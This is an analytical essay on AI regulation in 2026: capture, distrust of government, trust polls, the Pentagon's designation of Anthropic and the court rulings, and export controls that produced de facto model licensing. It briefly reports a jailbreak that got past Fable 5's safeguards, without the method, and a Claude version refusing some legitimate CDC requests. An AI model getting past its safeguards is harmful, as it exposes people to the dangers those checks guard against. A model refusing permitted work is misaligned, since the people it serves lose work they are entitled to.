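This is mainly an argument that regulation will be unworkable. If developers would have behaved the same way without the rules, a captured regulator wastes money but may do little other damage. It becomes worse than having no regulator if it keeps out competitors, or if its approval reassures people about a model they would otherwise have distrusted.

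Kokotajlo supports regulation, but he told Ngo that capture was the most likely outcome. He was particularly worried about rules under which companies test their models and add safeguards where they find problems. He thought such rules could easily produce a "selective pause" that stopped smaller developers and spared the large ones that most needed to stop. He wrote that his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI.

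He responded by favoring rules that are harder to corrupt. At a minimum, he would make companies tell the public what their most capable internal systems can do and explain why they believe those systems will behave as intended. A company could still give a poor explanation, but outsiders could see that it was poor. He also thought a complete pause would be harder to capture than a complicated set of conditions.

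Ngo complained that supporters of strict rules had written very little about how capture might increase the danger from AI. Another participant answered that nearly everyone he knew in AI policy had thought about the problem. Ngo did not dispute this but wanted papers, or at least blog posts, rather than brainstorming. The exchange contains plausible reasons to expect capture but no estimate of how often it happens or how much harm it does.

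The fear of capture is also in tension with Patel's fear of a despot. Both fears could be justified for the same regulator, since officials might favour a developer that supports them and punish one that doesn't. But a critic who relies on both should say which danger is more likely under a particular law, because a remedy for one can make the other worse.

### The companies hold power too

These arguments all describe what could go wrong with a regulator, but none shows that the alternative is better, since companies would still make decisions that affect everyone else. A commenter called cousin_it asked Tabarrok why anyone would distrust governments for looking no further than the next election and then rely on firms that look no further than the next quarter's profit.

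Tabarrok answered that firms are better than governments at taking account of future costs. He gave the example of a retiring farmer, who won't exhaust the soil in his last season because that would lower the farm's sale price. A politician at the end of his last term lacks this incentive because he has nothing comparable to sell.

A farmer has a reason to protect his own soil because damaging it lowers the price of his farm, but that price gives him no reason to protect his neighbour's well. The risk AI labs create is more like damage to the well, because it is largely an externality. Tabarrok conceded that the incentives of firms are "very misaligned in important ways", but still asked whether government could be relied on to improve them.

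Cousin_it also objected to the argument about politicians because, if elected representatives cared only about themselves, they would sell every decision to the highest bidder and democracy would be pointless. Voters often choose people who care about what happens after they leave office. A term limit is therefore not enough to show that politicians will be reckless about AI, though they may still be unreliable.

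Patel thinks nobody is qualified to oversee the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and he sees no reason to expect the Pentagon or the White House to do it better than private companies. He relies on competition among many developers to keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. He agrees that leaving the technology in private hands would be unacceptable if a single company gained an insurmountable lead and might use it to take over the world. The case for trusting companies more than the state therefore depends partly on a forecast of how many companies will remain at the frontier.

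### Whether supporters of oversight are hypocrites

The Pentagon's action also drew an accusation from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. Anthropic and many of its supporters had asked for regulation for years and were now objecting to how the government used its power.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for more oversight of frontier AI, replied in 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026). He compared himself to someone who supports a law letting the fire chief close streets for public safety. If the chief starts closing streets at random and demanding bribes from drivers, that person can object and still think a fire chief needs the power. Wiblin thought Andreessen had reduced a question about who controls AI, for what purpose and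 on what terms to a choice between more government and less.

Wiblin is right that it is not contradictory to want the government to test models for dangerous capabilities and to oppose its forcing a company to assist with surveillance. But his example does less to answer the distrust objection, because the fire chief could demand bribes only after the law had let him close streets. Patel accuses Anthropic of naivety, not hypocrisy, because he thinks the company was asking for a law that would have made the pressure on it even harder to resist.

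Wiblin attributes a different charge of naivety to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that a government will inevitably try to destroy a company that builds something as powerful as AI and then sets conditions on its use. Wiblin answered that an abuse can be predictable without being acceptable. That is a good reason to protest against the abuse, but people designing a law still have to plan for it. Wiblin makes a similar point when he suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits on his own power because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

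### A break-even example

Some invented numbers illustrate the distrust objection. Suppose a good regulator would use a law to avert 10 units of harm, and a bad one would abuse it and add 30. If the regulator has a probability *p* of being good, the law averts 10 × *p* units on average and adds 30 × (1 − *p*). It is worth having only if it averts more harm than it adds, which requires *p* to be above 75%.

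Patel points out that the federal government already controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces antitrust law and holds contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic's chips and funding. Now suppose that officials who wanted to abuse their power could do 80% of the same damage without the new law. The law would then add only the remaining 20%, or 6 units, and would be worth having if *p* were above 6 / (6 + 10), or 37.5%.

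| Share of the abuse that would happen anyway | Harm added by the new law | Chance of a good regulator needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 75% |
| 50% | 15 | 60% |
| 80% | 6 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 3 | 23% |

Evidence that officials already abuse old laws therefore strengthens Patel's argument by making a good regulator less likely, but weakens it by suggesting that a new law would do less extra harm.

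The second effect is easy to exaggerate, because officials may do less harm under old laws than they could. Suppose old laws would let them do 80% of the harm, but courts and delays would stop half of that. Then only 40% of the harm would happen without the new law, so the new law would add 18 units of harm and the threshold would rise to about 64%. A statute written for AI might well be quicker to use and harder to challenge than one that officials had to stretch.

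The example also assumes that every regulator is either good or abusive. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a good regulator, a 20% chance of an abusive one and a 30% chance of a captured one that prevents no harm and adds 3 units of harm by weakening competition. If abuse adds 30 units, the law does 1.9 units more harm than good on average. If it adds only 6, the law does 2.9 units more good than harm. In this case, the risk of capture matters much less than how much new power the law gives to an abusive official.

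A law that looks acceptable under a government that voters can remove may do far more harm than good if it helps that government avoid removal. Suppose the law lasts for five presidential terms, each with an 80% chance of a good regulator. At the original figures of 10 and 30, it averts 2 units more than it adds in an average term, or 10 over the five terms. But there is about a 67% chance that at least one of the five regulators will be abusive. If the first abusive regulator uses the law to stay in power for all the remaining terms, the average gain of 10 becomes an average loss of about 42.

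Averages are also a poor guide to harm that nobody can undo. People can repeal a law that turns out to be an ordinary mistake, but they can't reverse human extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Irreversibility doesn't clearly favour either side, because the lack of a law could contribute to extinction and the abuse of one could contribute to dictatorship. People also disagree about which is worse. Rudi C, another participant in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, preferred human extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state. Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarianism, thought advanced AI itself made such a state more likely and supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent it.

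Even good regulation has a downside, which the 10 units must already reflect. Matthew Barnett argued that if advanced AI could save many lives, a year's delay would let people die who might have lived. As a rough measure, he used the share of people who die in an ordinary year, about 0.7%. A one-year pause would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than that to be worthwhile for people alive today. Kokotajlo accepted the figure for people who mainly want to help the present generation, but guessed that a pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least 10 percentage points. Barnett thought a pause might meet the 0.7% bar, but doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would make AI safer.

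### What the polls say about trust

A poll can show whether distrust leads people to reject regulation. But it measures how much people trust officials, not whether officials deserve that trust, so we can't use it to estimate the chance of getting a good regulator.

Most Americans have little confidence in the government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which 67% had not too much or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively", and 59% had not too much or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". In May, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that two-thirds of 2,064 adults thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that people used AI appropriately.

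Distrust also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the 2026 answers with those from 2024, when Joe Biden was president:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
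| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Democrats' distrust of the government rose by 20 points while Republicans' fell by nine. Many people seem to have been judging the administration in office.

A poll that named the administration shows this more directly. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, published a December 2025 poll that asked 1,800 people how much they trusted the Trump administration to regulate AI "in a way that protects the public". About 36% said a great deal or a fair amount, and 55% said not a lot or not at all. When asked who benefited most from the president's AI policies, 49% chose Big Tech, which suggests that many people are worried about capture.

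When asked to compare institutions, people express no more trust in AI companies than in the government. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, which YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but this result is unfavorable to AI companies, including Anthropic. In the same survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI.

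Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) put the choice more directly to 1,690 adults, while Anthropic and the government were arguing over the safety of a new model. Asked whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe", 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% didn't know enough about the dispute to say. In safety disputes generally, 49% thought the government should have the final say and 15% preferred the companies. Respondents were also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation, with 43% saying the industry's proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies and only 9% saying they were designed mainly to protect the public.

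In the same Verasight poll, 81% supported letting the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". This wording makes it easy to agree because it implies that the finding is correct and doesn't mention that officials might misuse the power. Respondents also had no option to say they were unsure.

Even so, other polls suggest that most people who distrust the government want it to do more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 68% said too little and 8% said too much. Among Democrats, who had less confidence in the government in Pew's survey, 80% said too little.

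Someone who doubts that the government will regulate AI "effectively" may expect it to be too weak, too friendly to the companies or too ready to punish critics. Patel fears only the last, and none of the polls separates it from the other two. The Annenberg results suggest that weakness is the more common complaint. This supports the view that regulation might be unworkable under the present government, but it is weak evidence that the public would prefer no regulation.

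## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a test case

In February 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and military contractor because the company would not drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its AI. The dispute was about a purchase rather than safety regulation, but it is the best evidence so far of what American officials may do to a frontier developer that defies them, and of how much the courts will stop.

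### From a contract to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed early facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

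Claude's customers agree to a usage policy. The military's version was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human deciding to. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

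In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon and now uses the title Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

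Amodei spent three months exchanging courteous emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. The public argument was less courteous. On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

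### What each threat could do

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. It is easiest to apply to standard goods such as steel or ventilators. The government might have used it to order Anthropic to keep supplying Claude without the two contract terms. It might have gone further and ordered the company to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. Hegseth issued neither order, so no court has decided whether the act authorizes them.

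A supply-chain designation does the opposite by shutting a supplier out. Congress created the first version in 2010, in what is now Section 3252 of the military code, because it feared someone might hide malicious code in the Pentagon's computer systems. The secretary may exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that run weapons or handle intelligence. The section does not let him exclude the supplier from other agencies or tell contractors to stop dealing with it in unrelated business.

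The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives officials a similar power with a looser definition of risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Pentagon used this law to order the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and to bar contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Contractors can still use Claude for anything else.

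The two threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that a company is essential to national security, while the second implies that it is a danger.

### The designation

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime.

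Hegseth then ordered the designation in a post, adding that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI was said to have obtained were "safety theater". He was judging a competitor on a bad day for his own company, so his view may not have been impartial. OpenAI's agreement suggests that the military had another frontier developer available, although replacing a model inside classified systems takes months.

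Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, relying on both statutes. By then federal agencies were already complying with the president's post. The Treasury, the State Department and the agency that oversees mortgage finance were among those that cut Anthropic off. More than 100 business customers asked the company what the government's actions meant for them, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

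| Government action | What it prohibited | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Any federal agency's use of Anthropic's technology | Lin found it unlawful and ruled that agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any dealings with Anthropic by any military contractor | Lin found it unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
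| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Supplying the military's national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| FASCSA designation, 3 March | Use of Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' Pentagon work | In force; an appeals court upheld it |

### The case for the government

Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what he may lawfully do with them. If suppliers could add their own prohibitions, a few companies run by unelected executives such as Amodei would be making military policy, and their influence would grow as the armed forces came to rely on their models. Hegseth made this point at the February meeting when he said his other vendors would never hold a veto over the department.

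The military also has to know that its tools will work in an emergency. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but a commander under attack can't wait for a software company to approve an exception. A version of Claude also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. That agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, but the episode showed that a model's built-in limits can block legitimate government work.

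Discussing contractors on CNBC in November, Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who was in the military's supply chain "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description appears to conflict with the record of the negotiations, in which Anthropic kept only two restrictions. But if a missile maker builds Claude into its product, the Pentagon can end up depending on terms it never signed.

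Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a moderate version of the government's argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

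These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else and to keep Claude out of the equipment contractors make for the military. They don't explain why a mortgage regulator had to stop using Claude, or why the Army's boot supplier couldn't use it.

Anthropic's defenders focus on that difference. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can leave, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. Hegseth instead tried to take away the company's other customers. Several government contractor associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment without any prior "findings or process". Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

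### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because it was challenging designations under two statutes. The California case covered the Section 3252 designation and the two social media posts. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended all three measures while the case continued. On 27 August she decided nearly all of the case in Anthropic's favour without a trial, finding that the important facts were not in dispute.

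Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

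Officials themselves had supplied much of the evidence of motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael wrote the only analysis behind the designation, a four-page memo in which he said that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearances. Lin noted in the order that nobody in the government mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

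The government's other conduct made it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cyber capabilities. The government argued that continued negotiations proved it was not retaliating, but Lin thought they showed that officials wanted to punish the company in public and then quietly make a deal.

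Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure. This had practical consequences, because officials made a mistake they could have avoided by asking the company. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, which it can't do because it has no access to a model once the military has installed it. Officials later dropped the claim and argued that Anthropic might instead tamper with a future version.

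The designation also failed under Section 3252. The section concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that this meant hidden attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The section also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, and Hegseth mentioned none in his letters to the committees. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

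Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means.

### The ruling in Washington

The challenge to the FASCSA designation went straight to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, which was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during the United States' war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

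On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks.
2. Training of this kind manipulates the design and operation of the product.
3. The statute does not require a bad motive for manipulation.
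4. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered necessary and permitted.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

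Katsas and his colleague also rejected the free speech and due process claims. They said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case, which concerned a narrower statute. The result is awkward because Hegseth made both designations on the same day in the same dispute, but only one court found retaliation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Republican presidents had nominated all three judges, so the disagreement did not simply follow party lines, though Trump had nominated both members of the majority.

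Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The FASCSA designation stays in force until the court acts.

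### What follows for AI regulation

No AI safety law played any part in the dispute. Officials relied on two procurement statutes and the president's authority over federal agencies, and they threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950. If Congress rejected every AI bill, a future defence secretary would still have all these powers. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that a safety statute would create the danger of political abuse.

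The dispute is better evidence that a stronger power would make the danger worse. The broadest of the February orders was Hegseth's ban on any dealings between military contractors and Anthropic. Read literally, it covered contractors that supply the company with chips and funding, so it could have hurt Anthropic's ability to train models as well as its sales. But no statute allowed the ban, and Lin suspended it within a month. Anthropic kept training and selling models, and on 19 November it went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. If Hegseth had been able to ask a friendly licensing office to suspend Anthropic's licence, the ultimatum would have had a statute behind it and threatened all of the company's frontier work. Anthropic might well have given in before the deadline. In that case there would have been no lawsuit, and the public might never have learned of the threat.

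A licensing office could also disguise retaliation more easily. Lin could infer a motive from angry posts and from a memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. A more careful official could delay a model by asking for another round of tests, without mentioning the company's politics. Each week of delay would cost the developer money, and a judge would have to decide whether the tests were technically justified.

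A safety regulator would have no contract to negotiate, so it might have less reason to bully a developer. Separating negotiation from risk assessment would have helped here, since Michael both negotiated for the Pentagon and wrote its risk assessment. But many of the agencies that dropped Anthropic had no part in the dispute. They acted because the president told them to, several of them on the same day, and a regulator under his direct orders might do the same.

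The two rulings also show how much depends on a statute's wording. Anthropic was protected under the law that refers to an "adversary" but not under the one that refers to "any person." Essays written about the dispute had warned about terms that can be read broadly, and the D.C. Circuit has now read "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse a task. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the same reading could apply to any of them that sells to the Pentagon.

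Procedural limits also did little to protect Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. FASCSA normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth skipped both by citing an urgent national security interest. The majority treated the procedural shortcomings as harmless because a hearing would not have changed his mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That reasoning gives a company less procedural protection when an official is more determined to punish it.

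Courts stopped the most extreme measures fairly quickly. Lin suspended the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, although her final ruling took six months. No court has suspended the FASCSA designation, and the 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce Hegseth's boycott by quietly giving no more work to companies that deal with Anthropic. A court would struggle to detect this kind of pressure.

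## How US model releases came to need government consent

Less than four months after the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers, the Commerce Department made the company withdraw its two newest models. OpenAI then held back its next model at officials' request. No statute requires a developer to get government consent before releasing a model, and the president had just signed an order that disclaimed any such requirement.

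### Mythos and the change of heart in Washington

The Trump administration started out hostile to government testing. On the first day of his second term, the president revoked a Biden order that had told developers to share safety test results with the government before releasing new models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

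White House officials objected when Anthropic proposed to expand this group from roughly 50 companies to 120. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that they cited security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the larger group and the government, which the company denied. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models.

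Officials were also drafting an executive order, but they disagreed about how strict it should be. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final version allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

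### What the June order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a procedure that would work roughly like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
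2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who can use the model to strengthen their defences before others get it.

The order calls this framework voluntary and says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But that limit applies only to the section itself, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a court could enforce. A developer could therefore decline to take part, but an agency could still use a different law against its model.

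### The export control of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past its safeguards.

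On the president's instructions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei on 12 June to say a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even those in the United States or employed by Anthropic. Amodei realised he would have to take the models offline, and called back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

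Export controls usually govern what leaves the country. But American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A developer that may not serve foreigners and has no record of its users' nationalities must therefore check every user or stop serving everyone. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and the order took effect at once, so it cut off all its customers, including the Americans whom the law did not restrict.

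Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and without public consultation, that it now needs a licence. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

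The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and someone who uses Fable 5 online receives answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a program in its finished, machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein points out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

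The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic was judging its own product, but cybersecurity experts told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem.

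### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to argue that it had already dealt with the jailbreak. CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough, according to the official who spoke to Axios. The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

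Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, a Commerce letter removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and for Anthropic's foreign employees, Tech Policy Press reported. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, 19 days after it had disappeared.

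In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. It made these promises while it needed the government's permission to sell its best product, though it might have agreed to much of this anyway, since it had cooperated on testing for nearly two years.

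### Why a request can work like an order

By then OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the first such request before a release. A source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

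OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. On 8 July Mills reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described the talks with officials as a "collaborative back and forth" in which OpenAI had made many changes.

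OpenAI had worked with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear may not have been its only motive. But a refusal would have been risky. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview, while Fable 5 was unavailable for 19. A company that counted only lost days would do better to comply if it thought a refusal had more than a 68% chance (13 divided by 19) of bringing a similar ban. If each day of a ban does twice as much harm as a day of delay, because customers have already built the model into their work, the threshold falls to 34%. A company that agrees to a request also has no order to challenge in court.

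It is hard to tell whether companies had to wait for government consent to release later models. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Anthropic has since put a successor, Fable 5.2, on general sale, and Google released its Gemini 4 models in the autumn. Officials might have approved both releases within days, or asked for changes that the companies never mentioned. Anthropic has promised the government early access, so officials probably test its major models, but testing amounts to consent only if the company has to wait for the result.

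### Licensing without published requirements

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, thought GPT-5.6 settled whether officials had singled Anthropic out or were starting a policy for the whole industry. He wrote *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) on 29 June, when OpenAI was still waiting for approval. The term "de facto licensing" fits what happened that summer, since two rival developers could not sell their best models to the public until officials agreed. It is less certain that the term still describes the system in December.

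*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, reached the same conclusion in August. It argued that the export control implicitly threatened every later model and made the framework "voluntary" in name only. The think tank also worried about what officials could do in secret. In its hypothetical example, they name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The think tank accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

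Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, had predicted that the June order would create compulsory approval. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which carries a disclaimer that it does not give OpenAI's views, he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He expected officials to keep refusing general releases until they had a safety standard. They instead cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 by 8 July without publishing one. The two companies fared better than Ball had feared, but their competitors learned little about how to get a model approved.

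Ball wrote that officials' security concerns were serious and that he had raised them himself inside the White House. He blamed people who had spent the previous year playing down catastrophic risks for leaving the government unprepared when a model like Mythos appeared.

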